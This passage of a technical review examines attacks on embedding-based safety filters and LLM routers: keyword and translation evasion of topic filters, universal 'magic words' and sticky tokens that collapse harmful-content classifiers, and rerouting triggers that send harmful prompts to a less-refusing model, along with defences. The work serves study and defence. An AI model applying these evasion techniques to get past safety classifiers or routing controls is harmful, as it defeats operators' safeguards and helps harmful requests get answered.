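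The experiment tried each question only once at each number of terms, but a real user can try again with different words. The SVM with bge-m3 refused 70% of the larger set at five terms. If each new attempt had an independent 30% chance of passing, about two thirds of the questions would get through within three tries. The attempts are not really independent, since some questions are harder to disguise than others, but the refusal rate for a single try still overstates the protection against a persistent user.

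The team suggests training the SVM on examples with added keywords, a repair that helped most of Gröndahl and colleagues' detectors.

### Requests in another language

An attacker might also try to evade a topic filter by writing in a language that its examples don't cover. Rzepka and colleagues tested this on filters whose examples were all in Japanese. They translated the 34 questions of the smaller test set into English with DeepL, a machine translation service, checked the translations by hand and sent them to the filters. They added no export-control terms this time.

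| Embedding model | Centroid, refused of 34 | SVM, refused of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 27 | 33 |
| Japanese BERT | 34 | 34 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 34 | 33 |
| bge-m3 | 28 | 33 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 34 | 34 |

On this test the SVM did at least as well as the centroid filter with every model except multilingual-e5, where it missed one question. Most of the misses came from the centroid filter with Sentence-BERT and bge-m3. It is unclear whether English contributed to these misses, since there are no results for the same questions in plain Japanese. With one Japanese term added, the same two filters refused 27 questions each, almost the same as in English.

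Rzepka and colleagues take the high refusal rates as a sign that multilingual models place English and Japanese texts with the same meaning close together. That may be true of these models, but refusing off-topic English questions is weak evidence for it, because Japanese BERT, which was not made for English, also refused all 34. A model that can't interpret a text may well place it far from every Japanese export-control question, and the filter will then refuse it regardless of its content. Testing whether a filter understands English requires checking that it answers permitted questions in English, but Rzepka and colleagues didn't include any.

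A request translated into an unfamiliar language may therefore get past a deny-list filter, as Kong warns, but a topic filter refuses whatever it can't match. This blocks the attacker but may also block an English-speaking researcher with a genuine question about export rules.

The two attacks have not been tested together. Rzepka and colleagues left Japanese terms out of the English questions because they assumed that a foreign attacker wouldn't know specialized Japanese vocabulary, though they plan to test mixed-language versions. The assumption seems optimistic, because an attacker could use the same translation service that the researchers did. If an embedding model aligns the two languages, English export-control terms should move an English request towards the Japanese centroid without any translation, so better alignment would help attackers as well as legitimate English-speaking users.

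## Words that shift the embedding of any text

In keyword augmentation, the added words have to resemble the permitted topic, but some other words change a text's similarity scores whatever the topic is. Adding one can raise the text's similarity to almost every other text, or lower its similarity to its own paraphrase. The first effect is possible because embeddings occupy only part of the available space.

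### The bias direction

In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between different Wikipedia entries. The average was 0.71 for the model sentence-t5-base and 0.36 for nomic-embed-text-v1, well above the value near 0 that one might expect for unrelated texts. The embeddings of all texts lean towards a common direction, called the bias direction, and this adds to every similarity score.

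The bias direction is easy to find. Average the embeddings of many varied texts, and the resulting vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ points along it. If every embedding has length 1, the length of $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ also gives the average similarity between texts drawn at random:

$$\text{average of }\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)=\boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}=\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2.$$

In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the first paper, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) report a mean vector length of 0.84 for sentence-t5-base and 0.59 for nomic-embed-text-v1. The squares of these lengths, 0.71 and 0.35, are in line with the earlier averages. Across all 38 models, the length ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. The typical model is probably less biased than this set suggests, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with a long mean vector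 after their first results.

The bias seems to come from the model more than from the texts. Ren and colleagues found that, in one multilingual model, the mean embedding of English sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the mean embedding over ten languages. They leave open why training produces this bias.

### What the bias does to a fixed threshold

A threshold of 0.65, WSO2's default, would be useless with sentence-t5-base. The similarities between unrelated entries had a standard deviation of only 0.03, so 0.65 lies two standard deviations below their average, and nearly every text would match every other. A topic filter would let almost anything through without any attack. With nomic-embed-text-v1, the same threshold lies almost six standard deviations above the average for unrelated texts. (WSO2's own example uses an OpenAI model, for which 0.65 may be reasonable.)

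A simple model shows how the bias squeezes the scores. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026) treats each embedding as a mixture of the bias direction $\mathbf{u}$ and a part $\mathbf{r}$ that is specific to the text and perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\mathbf{e}=\rho\,\mathbf{u}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbf{r}.$$

If all texts have the same $\rho$, the similarity between a message $\mathbf{q}$ and a stored example $\mathbf{d}$ is

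$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\cos(\mathbf{r}_q,\mathbf{r}_d).$$

For sentence-t5-base, $\rho^2$ is 0.71, so texts with nothing in common score 0.71, identical texts score 1, and every degree of relatedness falls between the two. Two texts whose specific parts have a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.86 with sentence-t5-base and 0.68 with nomic-embed-text-v1.

The bias doesn't change the order of the scores in this model, so a search engine that returns the ten closest documents would return the same ten with or without it. Filters are affected because they compare the score with a fixed threshold.

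For the same reason, a model can be good at ranking texts and still need an unusual threshold. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 ways of scoring similarity on 19 models. Cosine ranked pairs of texts about as well as any alternative for most models trained to compare texts, including some from the E5 family. Yet E5 models are among the most biased in Ren and colleagues' set. The two findings are compatible because Parupudi sorted models by how much their embeddings vary along a few dominant directions, while $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ measures where the embeddings are centered.

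Language models used as embedding models without further training can be much worse. With GPT-2, Parupudi found an average similarity of 0.996 between random sentences, so a threshold would have to separate texts by differences in the third decimal place.

### How one word can move any text

A word that pushes every text towards the bias direction would make any text it is added to more similar to almost all others. Liang and colleagues looked for such words in five models. The table gives the average similarity between unrelated texts before and after adding the most effective single word to one of them. The last column gives the highest average any text can reach, which is the square root of the first column. A text would reach it by pointing exactly along the bias direction.

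| Model | Unrelated texts | With the added word | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The effect differs a lot between models. The word covers more than half the distance to the maximum in sentence-t5-base and the Jina model, but about a seventh in e5-base-v2.

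Liang and colleagues also prove that a word which makes every pair of texts very similar must move every text close to the bias direction. The theorem is correct but doesn't describe these models, because it assumes similarities near 1. With sentence-t5-base, no added word can raise the average similarity above 0.84.

An added word can also lower similarity scores. Liang and colleagues paired Wikipedia entries with simplified versions and found words that reduced the similarity between them. The average fell from 0.96 to 0.89 with sentence-t5-base, from 0.90 to 0.76 with nomic-embed-text-v1, and from 0.97 to 0.34 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model. An attacker facing a deny-list filter would want such a word, because one that raised a message's similarity to everything would also raise its similarity to the forbidden examples.

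Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, studied the same phenomenon independently in 40 embedding models. They searched for "sticky tokens", vocabulary entries that pull the similarity of any two sentences towards one fixed value when someone inserts them repeatedly. A token counted as sticky if

$$\left|\cos(\mathbf{e}(s_1),\mathbf{e}(s_2+t))-u\right|\le\epsilon$$

held for all the sentence pairs they tested. Here $s_2+t$ is the second sentence with eight copies of the token, $u$ is the average similarity between the model's own vocabulary entries, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen for each model. They found 868 sticky tokens, between 2 and 103 per model.

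Pulling scores towards one value sounds different from raising them, but both follow from the same arithmetic. If the message and the stored example lean towards the bias direction by different amounts, the formula becomes

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\rho_q\rho_d+\sqrt{(1-\rho_q^2)(1-\rho_d^2)}\,\cos(\mathbf{r}_q,\mathbf{r}_d).$$

The word in the table's first row raises $\rho_q$ from 0.84 to about 0.94. The first term then rises from 0.71 to 0.79, and the factor in front of the last cosine shrinks from 0.29 to 0.19, so the message's own meaning counts for about a third less. As a result, the similarity to unrelated texts rises by 0.08, while the similarity to a text that used to match perfectly drops from 1 to 0.98.

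That loss of meaning harms other uses of embeddings too. Chen and colleagues inserted sticky tokens into the texts of a search test about scientific claims. The score of sentence-t5-base fell from 45.8 to 26.8, but only to 44.6 when they inserted ordinary tokens instead. With sticky tokens, the score of a larger model, UAE-Large-V1, fell only from 73.9 to 72.6.

### What this means for a topic filter

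Neither team attacked a topic filter, but the formulas can be used to estimate roughly how such an attack would work. Suppose a bank builds a centroid filter on sentence-t5-base from many example questions, and the specific parts of any two examples have a similarity of 0.5. The scores against the centroid would then be as follows.

| Message | Similarity to the centroid |
|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 0.77 |
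| The same question with the added word | 0.85 |
| Typical banking question | 0.92 |

The word has nothing to do with banking, yet adding it closes about half the gap between an unrelated question and a genuine one. It works because the centroid has a large component in the bias direction. Whether the message passes depends on how far the operator lowered the threshold to admit unusual but legitimate questions. Keyword augmentation can close more of the gap, since banking terms supply the banking-specific component that this word lacks. An attacker could also combine the two methods.

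### The attack on embedding classifiers

Liang and colleagues tested the words on embedding classifiers that detect harmful text. They trained the classifiers on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, using logistic regression, an SVM and a small neural network. One set checked the user's input and another checked the language model's output. The attacker targets the output classifiers by asking the model to include one of the words in its answer.

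The first classifiers used embeddings from sentence-t5-base, and adding a single word lowered their AUC to near chance. The team then switched to larger embedding models. The table gives the results for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which has about seven billion parameters. Each range covers eight different words.

| Classifier | Input, clean | Input, word added | Output, clean | Output, word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
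| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.82 | 0.23–0.53 |
| Small neural network | 0.88 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.78 | 0.16–0.39 |
| SVM | 0.87 | 0.41–0.54 | 0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |

At the worst AUC, 0.16, the classifier ranked about 84% of the pairs of harmful and harmless answers in the wrong order, far worse than guessing.

This can happen when only the harmful texts carry the added word, as in a real attack. Suppose a detector gives harmful texts a score of 0.8 and harmless ones 0.3, and the word lowers the score of any text by 0.6. The harmful texts now score 0.2 and rank below every harmless one, so the AUC is 0. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't fix it, because the detector still ranks harmful texts without the word correctly, and the reversal would let those through and block harmless users.

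Five of the eight words came from searches on two smaller models, sentence-t5-base and nomic-embed-text-v1. They reduced the AUC of the input SVM to between 0.43 and 0.54. The three words found on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct reduced it to between 0.41 and 0.43, so the words from the smaller models were nearly as effective. An attacker may therefore be able to find words on a model they can run, without knowing which embedding model the filter uses. Liang and colleagues' faster search methods took about a minute or less on one graphics processor, compared with 16 hours for trying the whole vocabulary.

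The attack was weaker on two models derived from Mistral's language model. The input SVM's AUC fell from 0.96 to between 0.67 and 0.87 with SFR-Embedding-Mistral, and to between 0.65 and 0.88 with e5-mistral-7b-instruct. No classifier on either model dropped below an AUC of 0.63. These are still large losses for a filter, but the classifiers kept ranking most harmful texts above most harmless ones.

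### Why the classifiers fail

Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training data. The embeddings of ordinary texts all lean towards the bias direction by nearly the same amount, so they form a narrow band. The classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless texts within that band. An added word moves a text's embedding out of the band and into a region with no training examples, where the classifier's output is arbitrary.

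If the word moves every embedding by roughly the same vector $\mathbf{d}$, it changes the score from a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ by roughly $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, whatever the text is about. Training does little to keep this change small, because the training texts hardly vary in the direction of $\mathbf{d}$.

Two results in the literature suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Liang and colleagues also tried words that push texts away from the bias direction. These should take a text out of the band as well, but they did not lower the AUC, and in some cases raised it. This fits the linear picture better: if moving one way lowers a harmful text's score, moving the other way should raise it. (These words had a smaller effect on similarity, however, so they may have left the texts inside the band.)

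The differences between models also fit poorly with bias as the main cause, since the most biased models should then have been the most vulnerable. Chen and colleagues found that the average similarity between single vocabulary entries was 0.74 for e5-mistral-7b-instruct but only 0.26 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, whose classifiers did far worse under attack. Similarity between single entries is an imperfect guide to similarity between whole texts. Still, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct also had the most sticky tokens of the 40 models, so the number of words that can shift a text's embedding may matter more than the size of the bias.

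Liang and colleagues compared text containing the chosen words with clean text, but not with text containing added ordinary words, so some of the fall could come from adding any out-of-place word. Chen and colleagues did test ordinary tokens. When they used the model e5-base to group newsgroup posts by subject, sticky tokens cut the score from 43.8 to 20.0, while ordinary tokens cut it to 22.2. Averaged over their tests, sticky tokens lowered the score by 2.2 points more than ordinary ones. Ordinary words are unlikely to push an AUC down to 0.16, but they might account for part of the smaller falls.

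Embedding classifiers can also be confidently wrong once embeddings move. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to embeddings to imitate an update of the underlying model. The AUC of a toxicity classifier fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. The paper describes the damaging noise as a turn of about 1°, but by its own formula the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of roughly 900 dimensions, which gives a length of about 0.6 and a turn of about 31°. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that tiny shifts break a classifier, but it does suggest that an operator can't rely on the classifier's confidence to detect that a text's embedding has moved.

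### The chatbot screenshots

Liang and colleagues also tried the words on public chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and SparkDesk. They present twelve cases in English and Chinese. In each, one screenshot shows the chatbot refusing a request, and another shows it answering after they added a word or an instruction to repeat one.

These cases are anecdotes, and nobody outside the companies knows which filters the products used or whether they relied on embeddings. The added text also reached the language model, so it may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse without affecting a filter. Chatbots' answers also vary by chance, which a single pair of screenshots can't rule out. A simple check would have been to repeat each request many times, with and without an ordinary word in the same place.

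Some of the successes are modest. In one, the chatbot still declined to describe violence in detail and outlined a story without explicit violence. Several others concern software activation codes. The classifier experiments are much better evidence that the attack works, though they don't show how often it would work against a deployed product.

### Subtracting the mean

If the problem is a component that all embeddings share, an operator can remove it. Liang and colleagues propose to estimate the mean embedding $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ from a large sample of texts, subtract it from every embedding and scale the result back to length 1:

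$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}=\frac{\mathbf{e}-\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}.$$

They call this renormalization. It needs no training, and they found that about a hundred texts were enough to estimate the bias direction well. In the example of the bank's centroid filter, it would reduce the unrelated question's score from 0.77 to 0, and the added word would no longer raise it. A typical banking question would score 0.71. An operator who makes this change must choose a new threshold.

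Liang and colleagues tested the defence on sentence-t5-base. It restored most of the AUC that the classifiers had lost to the added words and improved their performance on clean text. They conclude that the defence can "eradicate" the risk from the words they found.

That is a narrow claim, because they had found those words by attacking the original embeddings. An adaptive attacker would search again with the mean subtracted. The corrected embeddings have almost no common direction left, so no word could make a text similar to everything. But subtracting the mean does not rule out words that consistently move texts against a linear classifier's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, which would lower their harmfulness scores. The defence also has not been tested on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, where the attack was strongest and the bias may be small.

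Ren and colleagues tested the correction on ordinary tasks, without attacks. They compared it with a variant that removes the whole component along the bias direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}=\frac{\mathbf{e}-(\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}})\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}-(\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}})\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\rVert},\qquad \hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}=\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}.$$

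This projection clearly improved text classification in 29 of the 38 models and clearly worsened it in none. It may also be a better defence than subtraction, because it removes a text's entire component along the bias direction. Subtraction removes the same amount from every text, so if an added word has pushed a text further along that direction, the excess remains. Nobody seems to have tested projection against the shifting words.

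The gains on ordinary tasks are small. In a closer comparison of five models, projection changed the average score by −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points, and most of the gain was in the two most biased models. Subtracting the mean without scaling back to length 1 made almost no difference. Search results got worse for a few models, including sentence-t5-base, so an operator who uses the same embeddings for search may want to correct only the copy that the filter uses.

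The sample texts should also be embedded the same way the filter embeds its inputs. Some embedding models expect an instruction in front of each text, and Ren and colleagues found that a classification instruction rotated one such model's mean embedding by about 30°. Using a mean estimated without that instruction would remove the wrong component.

### Why stronger corrections can backfire

Standardization goes a step further than subtracting the mean. It also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. According to the text of Liang and colleagues' appendix, this gave no significant protection and sometimes lowered the AUC. (The caption of the accompanying figure claims the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

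They attribute this to how little ordinary texts vary along the bias direction. Standardization divides by that small variation, which magnifies the shift caused by the added word. It magnifies differences in meaning less, because those lie mostly in other directions.

Ren and colleagues' results on ordinary tasks are consistent with this. They tried whitening, which equalizes the variation along every direction in the data instead of along each coordinate. It lowered the average scores of all five models by 0.6 to 5.2 points, with the largest drop in the most biased model. Parupudi likewise found that removing the ten dominant directions helped models with crowded embeddings but slightly harmed the others, where those directions carried useful information.

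### Cleaning the vocabulary

An embedding model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), and some hardly ever occur in its training data. Liang and colleagues suspect that these rare tokens cause much of the trouble. Training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears, so a rare token's embedding stays close to its random starting value, which may happen to push texts along the bias direction. Language models have a similar problem with "glitch tokens", which make them produce erratic output. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to too few occurrences in the training data.

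Liang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving misspellings, leftover markup, tokenization errors and rare foreign words out of the vocabulary. For a finished model, they suggest resetting such tokens to an average value and training the model a little more, but they tested neither remedy.

Chen and colleagues' list of 868 sticky tokens gives reason to doubt that cleaning would be enough. About 7% were special markers that the model uses internally, and 22% contained characters outside the English alphabet. Most of the rest would survive cleaning, because many are ordinary English words or common word endings. At least six of the eight words that worked against gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct would also survive, because they appear in any English dictionary. Removing foreign words would also harm customers who write in other languages.

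Whoever trains the model has to do the cleaning, because a bank that buys embeddings from a supplier can't change the vocabulary. The bank could still strip special markers from incoming messages and refuse messages that repeat one odd word many times, which would stop the crudest versions of the attack.

A filter could also look for messages that are unusually close to texts on many different subjects. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) applies this idea to search systems, where attackers plant documents that appear in the results for many unrelated queries. The detector can compare embedding search with keyword search, since a document built to fool one may not rank well in the other. A filter could score each message against a few texts about unrelated subjects. A message that scores equally high against recipes, football reports and mortgage questions probably owes its scores to the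 bias direction. This check would miss words that move a text in some other direction.

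## Steering a request to a different model

Some attackers send requests the product would answer anyway, but they want a different model to answer them. In a rerouting attack, the attacker adds text, called a trigger, to the request to change which language model the router picks.

### How model routers choose

Suppose the bank's chatbot can answer with either a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. A question about opening hours doesn't need the strong model. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) presents four open-source routers that choose between two such models, and the main studies of rerouting attacks use these routers as targets.

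Each router estimates a win rate, the probability that the strong model's answer to a request $q$ would beat the weak model's. It compares the estimate with a threshold $\alpha$:

$$R(q)=\begin{cases}\text{strong model} & \text{if } P(\text{strong wins}\mid q)\ge\alpha\\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A higher $\alpha$ sends more requests to the weak model and saves money. Operators usually use sample traffic to set $\alpha$ so that a chosen share of requests, such as half, goes to the strong model.

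The routers learned win rates mainly from about 65,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. These labels record which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, but not whether the request should have been answered.

The four designs differ in how they get from the request to the win rate.

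The similarity-weighted router embeds the request and compares it with every request in the training data. In the two-model form that Ong and colleagues give, the win rate works out as a weighted vote:

$$P(\text{strong wins}\mid q)=\frac{\sum_i 10^{\,1+S_i}\,y_i}{\sum_i 10^{\,1+S_i}}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the rescaled cosine similarity to the $i$-th past request, and $y_i$ is 1 if the strong model won the comparison on that request and 0 if it lost. A past request with $S_i=1$ has only ten times the weight of one with $S_i=0$, and there are tens of thousands of past requests, so the win rate stays close to the overall average for almost any new request.

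The matrix factorization router takes its name from a method for recommending films and products. It learns a vector for each language model and combines it with the embedding $\mathbf{v}_q$ of the request to score how well that model would answer. The win rate depends on the difference between the two models' scores. For a fixed pair of models, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{strong wins}\mid q)=\sigma(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_q+c),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

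with a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}$ and a fixed number $c$. This is logistic regression on an embedding.

The BERT router uses a BERT model with all its parameters retrained to summarize the request as a vector, then applies logistic regression to that vector. This embedding is made for the routing task, and the router does not compare it with stored examples. The fourth router is a retrained Llama 3 language model with eight billion parameters. It processes the request as text and outputs the win rate without a separate embedding step.

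### When the cheaper model refuses less

If both models refuse harmful requests equally often, the router affects only cost and quality. Otherwise it also affects safety. Let $w$ be the share of harmful requests that go to the weak model, and let $h_w$ and $h_s$ be the shares that the weak and strong models answer. The whole product then answers a share

$$h=w\,h_w+(1-w)\,h_s.$$

Moving requests to the weak model raises $h$ in proportion to the gap $h_w-h_s$.

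Models can differ greatly in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) paired GPT-4o with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, and tested both on 50 harmful prompts. Mistral-7B answered all of them, whether plain or disguised with either of two jailbreak methods. GPT-4o refused every plain prompt and every prompt disguised with one method, but answered 60% of those disguised with the other.

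Three of Ong and colleagues' routers then chose between the two models for the harmful prompts, with no trigger added. The matrix factorization router sent only 4% of the prompts to GPT-4o, the BERT router 8% and the Llama-based router 48%. By the formula above, a product with the matrix factorization router would answer about 96% of these prompts without a rerouting attack, although its strong model would have refused them all.

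Kassem and colleagues found that the routers sort requests by category more than by difficulty. Nearly all coding and arithmetic questions went to GPT-4o, including trivial ones that the weak model could answer equally well. Harmful prompts are usually neither, which may help explain why they go to the weak model. The training votes may also contribute, since people who ask for harmful help may prefer the model that gives it, but Kassem and colleagues didn't test this.

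Among commercial routers, Amazon's router for Meta's models sent 69% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model, while its router for Anthropic's models sent 10%. How much this difference affects safety depends on how well the weaker model in each family refuses harmful prompts.

### Triggers that work on any request

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, treat the problem as one of "control plane integrity". The control plane is the software that decides which models handle a request. It has integrity if users can't subvert its decisions through what they write. Shafran and colleagues state this relative to the operator's policy, for instance that

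$$\frac{\text{requests sent to the strong model}}{\text{all requests}}\le\epsilon.$$

An attack succeeds if the attacker's messages make the system break the policy. The attacker may want to run up the operator's costs or to profit from arbitrage. If an app charges $X$ per question and the strong model would cost $Y$ directly, a user who always reaches the strong model saves $Y-X$ each time.

The triggers are ten tokens long and look like random fragments of words and code. An automated search chooses the tokens by how much they raise the router's score. The search doesn't depend on a particular question, so an attacker can find one trigger and put it in front of every later message.

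Shafran and colleagues tested all four routers on open-ended questions (MT-Bench), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They set the thresholds to send about half the questions to each model. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of questions that changed model across the three question sets. The third column is a control, with random tokens in place of a trigger.

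| Router | Trigger, weak to strong | Random tokens, weak to strong | Trigger, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 90–100% | 49–97% | 9–48% |
| Matrix factorization | 78–100% | 6–34% | 67–78% |
| BERT | 100% | 14–62% | 29–80% |
| Llama-based | 73–95% | 38–68% | 1–5% |

Random tokens alone move many questions to the strong model, so part of the effect comes from adding any odd text. The rest comes from the search, which accounts for most of the effect on the matrix factorization router.

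The formulas help explain why one trigger can work for every question. A trigger that shifts every embedding in the same way, as the words Liang and colleagues added to harmful texts did, changes the matrix factorization router's score by about the same amount each time. The similarity-weighted router, however, fails because its win rates are so close together that a tiny increase moves most questions over the threshold, and Shafran and colleagues did observe that its score hardly rose during the search. The BERT router changed its decision on every question, so the weakness also affects routers that don't use general-purpose embeddings.

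Plain instructions to the router worked much less well. Shafran and colleagues tried four English instructions to treat the question as hard. With the matrix factorization router, none of them moved any question to the strong model, and on GSM8K all four sent the weak model every question that had been going to the strong one. These routers classify text and don't follow instructions in it. One instruction did succeed on almost every question with the BERT router, perhaps because its wording happened to resemble hard questions.

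The triggers didn't make the answers worse. In a smaller test with a GPT-4 model as the strong one, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90% because more questions reached the better model. Language models handle noisy input well, unlike the routers in front of them. Sometimes the response mentioned the jumbled text and then answered the question anyway.

### Routers the attacker can't inspect

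To test an attack without access to the target router's scores, Shafran and colleagues searched for triggers on one router and used them on another. On average, the triggers moved 70% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, compared with 94% when the attacker had access to the target. Triggers of 50 tokens raised the transfer rate to 84%. The test favours the attacker because all four routers were trained on the same comparisons.

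Tests on commercial routers in late 2024 are better evidence. Shafran and colleagues added the 40 triggers they had found on the open-source routers to 72 MT-Bench questions.

- Unify's router, which they had set to split the questions about evenly between GPT-4o and the cheaper Mixtral, moved 79% to 91% of Mixtral's questions to GPT-4o. The bill rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- OpenRouter's automatic mode normally sent 96% of the questions to a Llama model. Nine of the 40 triggers made it send every question to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the cost. The others had no effect.
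- NotDiamond's router moved only 15% to 21% of the weak model's questions. It had already been sending 82% of all questions to GPT-4o, however, so these rates rest on about 13 questions.

Since none of these companies took part in the search, the results show that an outsider can sometimes reroute requests without sending the target any test messages, though success varies greatly between products.

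### Filtering by perplexity

Jumbled triggers look easy to detect. Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and random fragments score high. A small, old model such as GPT-2 is good enough for the calculation, so the filter is cheap.

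The defense worked well at first. Shafran and colleagues tested it on GSM8K questions with a trigger for the similarity-weighted router, and a threshold of 55 caught 97% of the attacks while flagging 3% of the legitimate questions.

They then made the attack adaptive by having the search also favour triggers with perplexity close to that of ordinary questions. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the attacks in that test. Over ten triggers per router, the filter's AUC averaged 0.66 to 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.50 to 0.55, close to guessing, on the other two question sets.

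Evading the perplexity filter made the attack less effective, though by varying amounts. The share of questions moved to the strong model fell from 100% to 66% with the BERT router on MMLU, but only from 100% to 98% with the matrix factorization router on GSM8K. A perplexity filter therefore stops attackers who make no effort to evade it and somewhat hinders the rest.

The formula also averages over the whole message, a weakness that keyword augmentation exploits in topic filters. A short trigger changes the result less as the question gets longer.

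Shafran and colleagues suggest that operators could also watch for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. But a customer with hard questions would look the same as an attacker, and an attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

### Three aims and three levels of knowledge

Sending requests to the strong model costs the operator money, but sending harmful requests to the weak model could be much worse. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared both, using the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one.

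Zhang and colleagues distinguish three aims. In cost escalation, the attacker sends simple questions to the strong model. In quality hijacking, the attacker sends hard questions to the weak model, so that someone else gets worse answers. They assume that the attacker in these two cases intercepts other people's messages, which is a demanding requirement. However, users can also add a trigger to their own messages to get a better model. In a safety bypass, a malicious user sends a harmful request to the model that is less likely to refuse it.

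The researchers also distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the router, including its internal weights. A gray-box attacker sees only the win rates. A box-free attacker supposedly knows nothing about the router and has a language model write a readable trigger based on examples of hard or easy questions. But the researchers picked those examples using the same four routers they went on to attack, so the box-free results may overstate how well an attacker with no knowledge of the router would do.

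The safety bypass test used 50 harmful questions, each in its plain form and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250 prompts. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts and GPT-4o to 10.4%. The table compares the success rates of the cost attack on GSM8K and the safety bypass. An attack succeeded if it switched the request to the model the attacker wanted.

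| Router | Attacker | Cost attack | Safety bypass | Harmful answers, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | gray-box | 99% | 92% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| | box-free | 63% | 63% | 42.8% → 63.7% |
| Similarity-weighted | gray-box | 90% | 45% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| | box-free | 79% | 10% | 45.2% → 46.7% |
| BERT | gray-box | 99% | 23% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| | box-free | 90% | 14% | 45.2% → 47.3% |
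| Llama-based | white-box | 69% | 6% | 40.4% → 39.0% |
| | gray-box | 86% | 9% | 40.4% → 39.5% |
| | box-free | 41% | 36% | 40.4% → 50.8% |

The cost attack worked against every router, but the safety bypass worked well only against the matrix factorization router. With the Llama-based router, two of the three attacks barely changed the share of harmful answers, while the box-free attack raised it by about ten percentage points.

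The formula for $h$ accounts for most of these numbers. The gray-box trigger for matrix factorization sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, so the expected share of harmful answers is $0.962\times 76+0.038\times 10.4\approx 73.5\%$, almost exactly the observed figure. The trigger apparently only changed which model answered, without making either model less likely to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues think the attack is harder in this direction because added text tends to make a request look more complex, especially if it contains rare or jumbled words. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, triggers meant to send questions from the Llama-based router to the weak model moved at most 5% of the strong model's questions, and they moved 21% to 55% of the weak model's questions to the strong one. The effect of jumbled words would explain why the readable box-free triggers did best against that router.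 Matrix factorization is the exception, perhaps because its formula is linear, so if one shift of the embedding raises the score, the opposite shift lowers it by the same amount. A trigger still has to produce that opposite shift, but the search evidently found some that did.

Short, plain harmful requests were the easiest to reroute. Adding a short trigger hardly changed where the BERT and similarity-weighted routers sent long jailbreaks built around nested fictional scenes, possibly because the trigger makes up so little of the message.

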